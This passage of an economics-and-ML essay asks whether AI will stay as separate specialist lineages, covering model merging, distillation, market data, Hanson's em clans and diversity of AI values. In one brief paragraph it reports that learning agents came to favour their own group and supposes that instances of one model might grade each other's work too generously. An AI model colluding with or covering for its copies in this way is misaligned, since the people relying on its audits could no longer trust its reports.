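Task arithmetic reduces this dilution by using larger coefficients. With both set to 1, the weight that only customs changed gets its full +0.4, but the disputed weight gets +0.2, which matches neither specialist's change. Another method, TIES, discards all but the largest changes from each specialist. Where the remaining changes conflict in direction, it keeps only those in the direction with the larger total. The disputed weight then rises by 0.4, which applies the customs change in full and drops the payroll change. A third method, DARE, drops many changes at random and enlarges the rest, so that fewer conflict. All of these methods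 work best when the specialists' changes conflict at few weights, or when a disputed weight is important to only one specialist.

### How much survives a merge?

Researchers often measure recovery, which is how much of the specialists' improvement over their common starting point the merged model keeps. If the starting model scores 60 on customs work and the specialist scores 80, a merged model that scores 75 has kept 15 of the 20 points gained, a recovery of 75 percent.

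In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) merged three specialists, one each in math, software engineering and following instructions. They had trained each one by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Plain averaging recovered 33 percent of the improvement, and task arithmetic recovered 86 percent.

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, did better by searching over several merging methods and settings. The best merges recovered 99.0 percent on average with 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 87.3 percent with 1.7-billion-parameter models. Combining the weights took minutes on an ordinary processor, although testing the candidates took more computing. Merging worked less well when the specialists' skills overlapped. Average recovery was 96.6 percent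 for specialists in math, instructions and tool use, but 87.9 percent for three specialists that all carried out long tasks step by step, which suggests that similar tasks can still require conflicting changes.

Reinforcement learning in a single field tends to leave a specialist close to its starting point, which makes merging easier. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied six specialists that had moved further because their developers first trained them on many worked examples. Averaging recovered only 24 percent, and TIES 42 percent.

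Averaging the specialists' weights recovered 74 percent of the business understanding specialist's gain, but the average scored below the starting model on general reasoning and multi-step business tasks. To find out why, the researchers moved the weights gradually from the starting model toward each specialist. Business understanding improved early. The other two skills improved little, or got worse, until the weights were almost the same as the specialist's, and an average never gets that close to any one specialist.

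These percentages can make the losses look larger than they are. The six specialists scored only 3.6 points higher than their starting model on average (73.7 against 70.1), so averaging them lost 2.7 points.

Longer separate training makes merging harder. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found this across several model designs, datasets and merging methods. It cites evidence that most of the benefit of merging comes from what specialists learn in their first pass through the training data. It also cites a proposal to alternate one pass of training with one merge. Developers who plan to recombine their specialists should therefore probably merge them often.

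The effect of adding more specialists is less clear. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with up to nine specialists and between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The average prediction error closely followed

error = floor + A / (k + b)

where k is the number of specialists and b is a small constant. If b is zero, A is the gap between a single specialist's error and the floor. Merging five specialists closes 80 percent of that gap, and merging nine closes 89 percent. Both the floor and A were generally lower for larger models.

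The curve starts from the average specialist's score across all nine fields, so its improvement doesn't necessarily mean that merging works better with more specialists. An algebra specialist does poorly in chemistry, so a blend of several specialists does better across the whole range. The result doesn't measure how much skill in algebra the algebra specialist loses when merged. With equal weighting, that specialist's changes count for only a ninth of the total when all nine are merged.

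### Training one model on the specialists' work

Many developers of large models use distillation instead. They start with one general model, train copies of it in different fields, and then train a single student model to reproduce what the specialists do.

In the simpler version, the specialists write answers and the student trains on them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes specialists in six areas: math, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, programming by agents, and searching by agents. DeepSeek trained each one from the same base with extensive reinforcement learning, then used them to generate training data for the final model. Models trained on this data performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

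The newer version is called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer, and the specialist for that field calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at the same point. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the student's probability for a token, q is the specialist's, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. Suppose the student gives "taxable" 80 percent and "exempt" 20 percent, while the payroll specialist gives them 30 and 70 percent. The loss is 0.53. If the student moves to 50 percent each, the loss falls to 0.09, and it reaches zero when the two agree. One advantage is that the student learns what to do after its own mistakes, which may never appear in a specialist's answers.

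This method spread quickly in 2026. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that use it. For V4, DeepSeek describes "independent cultivation" of the specialists followed by consolidation into one model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven specialists this way, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining five. The KAT-Coder team chose this method because averaging weights or training on one field after another often improved one skill but weakened another.

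The largest of these groups, in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), had twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Only one specialist has to check each answer, so checking a given number of answers takes the same amount of computing with twelve specialists as with two. The developers kept one specialist at a time on the graphics chips and the others in ordinary memory.

Ma and colleagues give the most detailed comparison for a large model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters.

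| Test | Before specialization | Specialist | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition math) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (using tools to help customers) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
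| τ²-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

Across the seven tests, the specialists gained a total of 41.3 points and the combined model gained 41.9. The combined model did slightly better than the specialists on five tests and worse on two. A company with this model would have little reason to keep using the specialists for these kinds of work.

On-policy distillation, the newer version, may not be worth the extra computing time. Xie and colleagues found that training on the specialists' successful answers worked about as well once they had tuned each method separately. For one set of 8-billion-parameter specialists, this simpler method took 26 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), compared with 383 for on-policy distillation. The 26 hours exclude the time needed to generate the answers, which is done only once. Xie and colleagues also repeated an earlier comparison in which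 on-policy distillation had led by 5.5 points. With better training for the simpler method, the lead fell to 0.5 points.

A developer might not need separate specialists, even temporarily. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model on all the fields together, and it recovered 92 to 104 percent of the specialists' gains. Ma and colleagues got 88 percent from joint training and 94 percent from distillation. Separate training still lets each team revise its own specialist without retuning the training for every other field.

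### When the specialists have moved too far

Distillation also becomes harder as specialists differ more from the student. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in medicine, law and tool use on worked examples, and specialists in finance and instruction following by reinforcement learning. Ordinary on-policy distillation into a 4-billion-parameter student recovered 43 percent of the specialists' gains. It almost completely failed on tool use, where the student's score rose from 5.3 to 7.9, compared with the specialist's 66.7. This is probably because the student rarely started a task the way the specialist would, so most of the specialist's corrections applied to attempts that were already going wrong.

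Kim and colleagues did much better by combining the two kinds of merging. They started from an average of the specialists' weights and tested the student after every 25 training updates. Whenever the student had recovered 60 percent or less of a specialist's gain, they added 30 percent of that specialist's weight changes. Tool use rose to 69.3 and overall recovery to 87 percent, although the student still lacked more than a third of the medical specialist's gain.

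Liang and colleagues also started from an averaged model, which scored poorly but made the student's predictions more like the specialists'. On general reasoning, the student and the specialist shared 69 percent of their 32 most likely next tokens before averaging and 75 percent after. The student then trained mainly on questions that the specialist got right and the original student got wrong, with every field weighted equally. A frozen copy of the averaged model served as an extra teacher to keep the student from losing abilities it already had.

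The first stage recovered 91 percent of the six specialists' gains, but only 61 percent without the frozen copy. A short final stage aimed at general reasoning raised the 91 percent to 97. On Kim and colleagues' five fields, the full method recovered 97.5 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for the earlier method.

The gap between the new method and the older ones is probably somewhat exaggerated. Liang and colleagues report that ordinary on-policy distillation recovered 30 percent and training on the specialists' correct answers recovered 11 percent. But they trained both alternatives at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment) as their own method. Xie and colleagues found that the best learning rate for training on recorded answers was about five times the best rate for on-policy distillation.

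The merged models in these experiments have the same number of weights as a single specialist. If a shortage of weights had been the main limit, as in the version of Becker and Murphy's model where weights replace hours, combining six fields should have considerably reduced skill in each. The models evidently had enough weights for all six, at least for improvements of a few points each.

But the specialists also came from the same starting model. Liang and colleagues' averaging step needs every specialist to have the same architecture and starting weights, and Ma and colleagues found that a shared origin was important for stable distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible way around this, in which the student copies how each specialist's preferences changed during training. If training raised the payroll specialist's score for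 "exempt" by 2, the student would be trained to raise its own score by 2, even if the two models began with very different scores. This could help combine specialists from different developers, as long as somebody still has each specialist's starting model.

### What if instances keep learning while they work?

In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing during use, so the customs instance might learn customs work through experience, as an employee does. A commenter on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argued that this would make instances incompatible, because each would store what it learned in its own way. Sharing an important skill reliably would then require cloning the whole instance that had it.

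Merging experiments suggest that specialists trained from the same base model can often be combined with small losses if they have been apart for only a short time. The longer they learn separately, the more plausible it becomes that they can't be merged back.

Averaging would also be a poor way to pool the experience of a very large group, because it preserves what most instances have learned, and the most useful thing to share is often something that only one of them knows. Suppose one instance out of a million discovers why a customs form keeps failing, and learning this raises a weight by 0.4. Averaging all million instances raises the weight by only 0.0000004, which is too little to preserve the discovery. Adding up everyone's changes would keep the full 0.4, but if the other instances each change the same weight at random by about 0.01, their changes add up to around 10 in one direction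 or the other, which is far larger than 0.4.

Even a single instance can forget earlier skills when it learns different things in turn. Ma and colleagues trained a model first on instructions, then on math, then on software. It finished with 98 percent of the instruction specialist's gain but only 57 percent of the math specialist's, and its math got worse while it trained on software. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), adjusting all of a model's weights produced impressive gains in chemistry but severely reduced its performance in other areas.

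Distillation can cause forgetting too. When Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on answers from 8-billion-parameter specialists, it recovered 93 and 99 percent of the specialists' gains on two sets of tasks, but its scores on other tasks fell by 9 and 15 points. On-policy distillation reduced those losses to 2 and 3 points but recovered only 77 and 73 percent of the gains.

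The usual reply to the incompatibility argument is that instances can share notes or summaries instead of weights, as *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* proposed for job knowledge. The commenter doubted that skills would always transfer that easily, because an instance's notes may rely on other things it has learned or use words in its own way. Another commenter compared shared skills to software libraries, which are easy to copy but hard to integrate, and which can bring in someone else's faults.

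For skills that don't fit in a note, a developer could train the next shared model on records of the instances' work. The developer wouldn't have to match up the instances' weights, and could repeat a rare but valuable example as often as necessary. Model training already pools experience in a similar way. In *Motif 3*, for instance, the student model writes 512 responses at a time, and training on all of them updates a single set of weights.

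That process works because a specialist scores every token. A customs instance, however, may not find out for months, if ever, whether its form was right, so someone would have to decide which of a million instances' lessons were worth keeping. The experiments with three to twelve specialists are weak evidence of how well merging lessons from that many instances would work.

### When is it worth staying separate?

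Two specialists should stay separate if

value lost by merging + cost of merging > value that other instances would gain

Suppose a customs specialist and a payroll specialist each earn a company $1 million a year more than their shared base model would. Liang and colleagues' method took 585 GPU-hours for six specialists, which would cost about $1,200 at the $2 an hour that *DeepSeek-V3.2* assumes for renting a similar chip. Suppose staff time and testing add $100,000 to the cost of any kind of merge.

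| Share of the gains that the merged model keeps | Value lost in the first year | Cost of merging | Merge if other instances would gain more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 percent (like TIES on the six specialists) | $1,160,000 | $100,000 | $1,260,000 |
| 97 percent (like the full method) | $60,000 | $101,200 | $161,200 |

Better merging methods make it much harder to justify keeping specialists separate, but the gain from merging may also be small. If customs jobs never involve payroll, and the company can easily send each job to the right specialist, the customs instances gain almost nothing from learning payroll. The company might still save money by running one model instead of two, which counts as part of the gain.

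The company can also keep the specialists' files after the merge, so it loses value only on jobs where the merged model replaces them. DeepSeek did something similar with V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version trained only on reasoning, with a smaller penalty for long answers. Speciale reached gold-medal standard in international math and programming competitions, while the general version served everyday users, who presumably don't want to wait for very long reasoning.

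The loss from merging also depends on when the company does it. If the specialists train on their own data for another year, the loss will probably be larger. A company that keeps putting off a merge that is only slightly unprofitable could therefore end up with permanently separate lineages without ever deciding to create them.

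## Would economic competition sustain separate lineages of AI?

Competition between companies already produces separate lineages. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek each develop their own models, and they don't pool what their instances learn. But this variety doesn't show that any one developer would benefit from variety among its own instances. Suppose there are five developers, and each runs a million copies of its own model. Two instances picked at random from the whole market would run on different models 80 percent of the time, even though there is no variety within any developer.

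Rival models might stay separate because customers want different things, or only because their owners refuse to share. In the second case, they could stay separate even if one pooled model would do every job better.

### What buyers use

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where application developers can rent hundreds of models and switch between them easily. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks sales there from February 2024 to October 2026. In the median week, ten model versions earned 88 percent of the revenue. The leading versions it examines, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were general models. After the middle of 2024, models missing from the independent benchmark list it uses, mostly small models and community fine-tunes, handled between 3 and 19 percent of the tokens. Specialists therefore seem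 to have a small share of this market, although the figures leave out fine-tunes that companies run on their own servers.

General models have different strengths. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that no single model led in every use, and that models with similar benchmark scores led in different uses. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took users from older versions of Sonnet, which suggests that those users wanted something other developers' models lacked.

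Each buyer's choices are less varied than those of the market as a whole. The table also includes *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which covers applications on OpenRouter, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users.

| Buyers | Share using two or more models | How they divide their use |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, mid-2025 (Demirer and colleagues) | About 50 percent | Most firms with several models put over 90 percent of their use on one |
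| Applications, up to April 2026 (*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*) | 35.8 percent | The median application uses one model for everything |
| Chatbot users (*Beyond Benchmarks*) | 82.4 percent | The average person uses 2.83 chatbots |

Firms may use more models than the first row suggests. Some of the data comes from Microsoft's cloud service, which didn't offer Anthropic's models at the time, so a firm that rented Claude elsewhere could appear to use only one model. The survey may overstate how many models people use, since its 170 active users were unusually interested in technology. Still, people can try three chatbots in an afternoon, while a company has to retest its software with each new model. When an application uses only one model, all its instances have the same weights, and any division of labor among them has to come from their roles.

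### Customized copies of open models

Some companies run their own specialists, usually by adapting an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. In a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee, the two chairmen found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were inexpensive, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

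Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb is using different models for different jobs, which is closer to our question than rivalry between developers. The figures show how heavily it uses them, but not whether one model could have done both jobs equally well.

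DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could replace the models in most other uses almost immediately. Models that are so easy to replace are probably not deeply adapted to DoorDash's work.

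The number of product names can also exaggerate how many lineages exist, because differently named models can descend from the same one. Cursor's Composer 2 began as a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but its origin became public only after an independent developer identified it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, told The Wire China that it was tracking a growing number of models derived from its own (*Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, 2025).

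Companies also divide work between models by price. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). DoorDash's technology chief said the company delegates "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, found that users gave high-value tasks to closed models, whose weights are unpublished, and large volumes of lower-value work to open ones. In these cases, the savings that Drexler expected from small specialists come mainly from cheap general models.

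By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). But closed models had cost about six times as much as open ones in 2025, and at that ratio 23 percent of the tokens would bring in about 64 percent of the revenue. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that the market became more concentrated among a few developers when measured in dollars.

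Developers sometimes split their product lines, then reunite them. xAI gained a large share of OpenRouter usage in August 2025 with Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. Less than a year later, its general model Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the coding in Cursor's test. DeepSeek combined its V3.2 specialists into one model, though it also released Speciale separately.

### How long does a lead last?

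Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96 percent in a year. Newer versions from rival developers take about four fifths of the lost share. This fraction depends on how closely a developer's own versions substitute for one another.

In their model of demand, a version with a capability score one standard deviation higher than another's gets about 15 times the share, all else being equal. A lead of half a standard deviation therefore gives it about four times the share. The measured decline implies that rivals improve by roughly 1.2 standard deviations a year, so a version that stopped improving would lose a half-deviation lead in about five months.

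The decline is much slower in some kinds of work. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and it doesn't decline in translation. Demirer and colleagues found that the models most used for translation and role-play are much less capable than the best available, so apparently many buyers stop looking once a model is good enough. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that buyers may also keep an old version because they have tested it thoroughly, even after stronger ones appear.

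A model can lose market share without losing much income. OpenRouter grew so fast that the median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than before. A specialist could therefore remain profitable for a while as its share shrank.

A developer's capability lasts much longer than customer demand for any one version of its model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next versions retains 50 to 61 percent of its value after a year, while the version itself retains 4 percent. A lineage can thus survive through a series of short-lived models, as long as the developer keeps training new ones.

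### Hanson's clans of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that an economy of copied minds would avoid depending on any single one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines a future in which computers run emulations, or "ems", of particular human brains. Anyone with the right hardware and permission can copy an em exactly. All the copies of one original person form a clan.

In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson disagrees with people who expect clans to transform the economy because copies of one person would have strong reasons to cooperate. Farming societies relied heavily on family clans, whose members cooperated closely. Industry needed people to move to cities, change jobs and deal fairly with colleagues from other families, but strong clans discouraged all of this and favored relatives over better workers. Industrial economies therefore suppressed clans, giving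 up some cooperation to gain flexibility and specialization, which Hanson considers "a huge net win".

He expects ems to make the same choice. Copies would have even stronger reasons to cooperate than relatives do, but firms that relied on one clan would suffer more from nepotism and from poor matches between skills and jobs. So he thinks em firms and cities would watch for nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

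Suppose a member of one clan produces 10 in law and 6 in accounting, and a member of another clan produces 6 in law and 10 in accounting. A firm that needs one lawyer and one accountant gets 16 if it hires both from the first clan, and 20 if it hires the lawyer from the first and the accountant from the second. To make up the difference, cooperation within the first clan would have to be worth 4 more than cooperation between the clans.

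Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* still predicts a fairly concentrated economy, in which most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, it also suggests that there may be a correlation between clan size and market size, with large clans tending to serve mass labor markets and small ones niche markets. The reason is mostly arithmetic. A clan that fills a fifth of 10 million accounting jobs must have at least 2 million members, while one that fills a fifth of 500 specialist translation jobs needs only 100. A small clan can't fill the accounting jobs, but a large clan could also supply the translators, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that small clans would keep the niche markets.

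Bryan Caplan, another economist, objects on Econlib that clans might never form. He thinks people would select obedient, robot-like ems and own them, so the ems would be "part of their human owners' teams, not their own". Today's AI models fit this description fairly well. A company can combine models from two developers in one team and keep that team separate from a rival's, even if the rival uses the same models.

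### What if the worker can be retrained?

Hanson's argument about matching skills to jobs depends on ems having lasting differences in talent. He assumes that people still don't understand brains well enough to reorganize them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. Ems also become inflexible with experience, as people do. A firm can train one em for a job and copy it a million times, but it can't give a brilliant lawyer the talents of a brilliant accountant.

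A developer can do something much closer to that with a model. If further training raised the first clan's accounting from 6 to 9.5 without harming its law, a firm that used only that clan would get 19.5, compared with 20 from using both. An advantage in cooperation worth more than 0.5 would then favor using one clan. Distillation can already move several specialists' skills into one model with small losses, at least when the specialists share a recent ancestor. The matching argument applies to AI only where retraining is expensive or damages other skills.

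The nepotism argument may be stronger. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which learning agents came to favor members of their own group over outsiders. If instances of one model were too generous when judging each other's work, a firm would have a reason to use a different model as its auditor, even if that model was no better at accounting. But the firm may need only two or three lineages for this, and it can rent the auditor from another developer.

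Hanson's historical comparison also links kinship with poor specialization, but copying can separate the two. Family clans harmed specialization because they gave jobs to relatives who lacked the skills, whereas an owner can train a copy before giving it a job. One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that a hand is specialized and still cooperates with the eye. Similarly, copies with different roles could cooperate closely without giving up the benefits of specialization.

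### Ownership, secrets and suppliers

Competition can keep lineages separate even when the separation doesn't improve anyone's work. OpenAI and Anthropic would each lose customers by giving the other its best weights, so neither does. Companies that adapt open-weight models to private records, such as a bank using its loan files, have the same reason not to share their versions, even if a combined model would serve all of them better.

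Governments can also keep lineages apart. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, and to support American open-weight alternatives. They found that leading Chinese developers are losing heavily while receiving help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. If both governments succeed, each country will have its own lineages, even if buyers in both would have chosen the same ones.

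Buyers have their own reasons to avoid depending on one supplier. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts. A contractor that relied entirely on Claude would have had good reason to want a replacement ready.

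Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance each year of losing access to its model for 30 days, at a cost of $100,000 a day. The expected loss is $150,000 a year, so a tested backup that prevents the whole loss is worth keeping if it costs less than that, even if it is slightly worse at every task. The backup has to come from a different supplier, since an adapter for the same model would probably become unavailable too. An open-weight model also gives some protection, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it if the developer changes the terms for later versions.

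### Protection against shared failures

If all of a society's AI instances share a hidden flaw, an attacker who finds it could disable or mislead all of them. Separate lineages limit this risk only to the extent that their flaws differ.

Suppose each model has a 2 percent chance per year of a flaw that stops every copy from working. If everyone uses the same model, all AI has a 2 percent chance of stopping each year. With five equally popular models and independent flaws, that chance falls to about 3 in a billion. The expected share of instances affected is still 2 percent, and the chance that at least one model fails rises to 9.6 percent. More frequent but smaller failures are usually better for society if hospitals can cope with losing a fifth of their AI systems but not all of them.

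In practice, flaws would not be fully independent, because developers train on similar text and copy one another's methods. If half of each model's 2 percent risk came from flaws all five shared, the chance of everything failing would fall only to about 1 percent.

Specialists that share a base model offer less protection still. The House chairmen warn that an adapted and renamed model carries the original's training and behavior into other products with its origin undisclosed. Versions of Qwen fine-tuned for customs and payroll might do very different work and still have the same weakness. Protection against shared failures is therefore a reason to have models with separate origins, but those models could all be generalists.

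Competition may not sustain enough separate lineages of AI, because a company that chooses a less popular model bears any extra cost itself, while everyone else benefits from a lower chance that the whole economy stops at once.

### Should one developer give its AIs different values?

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* makes the most direct case for a single developer to create different AIs. A constitution here is a document, used in training, that defines the values a developer wants its AIs to have. The paper argues that each leading laboratory should write many constitutions and create many kinds of AI from them, because this would reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, "unlock emergent value" and avoid locking in one set of values.

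The argument about risk resembles the one about shared failures, because a serious moral mistake in one constitution would not affect AIs trained on the others. The argument about legitimacy would apply even if every constitution were harmless. People disagree about how to weigh honesty against kindness, for example, and may object if one company settles the question for everybody.

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of unmet demand. The study compared the default behavior of 23 leading models with the preferences of 1,649 people in the United States, using trade-offs among safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. All five values had supporters, and the largest group included less than a third of participants.

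They then measured regret, roughly how far the available models fall short of what each person prefers. Offering two idealized models, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, would produce 47 percent less average regret than offering all 23 existing models. Adding three well-chosen types could reduce average regret by up to 81 percent. These results support deliberate diversity but also suggest that a handful of types could provide most of the benefit, at least for these five values. Many users could also get some of what they want by changing a model's instructions, without new weights.

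It isn't clear how much rival developers' models already differ in values. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) classified 627 clauses from 40 constitutions drafted by AI models and found that each model family favored different themes. But *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, by a writer at OpenAI, compared ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to the same prompts and found them "more similar than different". Both findings can be true, since models may choose different topics when writing a constitution but still give ordinary users similar answers.

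More constitutions would also mean more testing. If checking each version cost $100,000, checking a thousand would cost $100 million every time the base model changed, compared with $500,000 for five. And AIs with different values don't necessarily have different skills. A thousand AIs trained on different constitutions could all be equally able to do both customs and payroll work.

### Could payment for results create specialists?

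*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes a system of credit for markets in which AI agents buy and sell services. When an agent completes a task with help from others, each helper would receive credit for its contribution, and so would any agents that had helped it. For example, an agent that earned $10 for a shipping plan might pass $3 to the customs agent it consulted, which might pass $1 to the agent that translated the form.

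Tomašev and colleagues expect this to encourage specialization. Agents that contribute more useful work could charge more and build a better reputation, so each would have a reason to find a niche where it has a comparative advantage and leave other work to agents that can do it at a lower relative cost. This is a proposal, without experiments showing that specialists would emerge or outperform generalists.

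In Qi and colleagues' market, payments passed back along a chain of agents and distinct roles emerged, even though all the agents ran on the same weights. Payment for results can evidently reward different roles without creating separate lineages.

A high income also gives others a reason to copy the customs agent. If anyone can do so, new copies will enter the market until the price of its work falls close to the cost of running it. The owner can then recover the cost of training only by improving the agent faster than others can copy it, or by keeping the weights or data secret. *Virtual Agent Economies* also cites evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If so, many users would want the same leading model to represent them.

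### Copying and the cost of duplication

Secrecy doesn't stop rivals from reproducing a model's abilities. Bot Mutiny reports that US agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had run large campaigns to train their own models on the outputs of American ones. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

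This kind of copying makes rival models more alike in ability, but it can also keep more developers in business. A developer that is behind can catch up for less than the leader spent, so it stays in the market with its own weights and owners. The number of organizations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 in 2025, and most of the newcomers made open models. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of capability was falling by about 70 percent a year, mostly because new versions offered more for the money.

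Training five leading models instead of one duplicates a large expense, but a large market can cover it. Suppose each model costs $500 million to train and needs replacing every year. Five developers would then spend $2 billion a year more than a single developer. If customers spent $50 billion a year on AI, the duplication would add 4 percent, which they might be willing to pay to avoid a monopoly.

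A developer that splits its own model into one line for customs work and another for payroll gains much less from the duplication. It has no competitor inside the company to keep secrets from, its customers still depend on one supplier, and two lines with the same base probably share many flaws. Unless the developer has promised to keep some clients' data apart or wants its AIs to have different values, the second line is worth its cost only if it does better or cheaper work.
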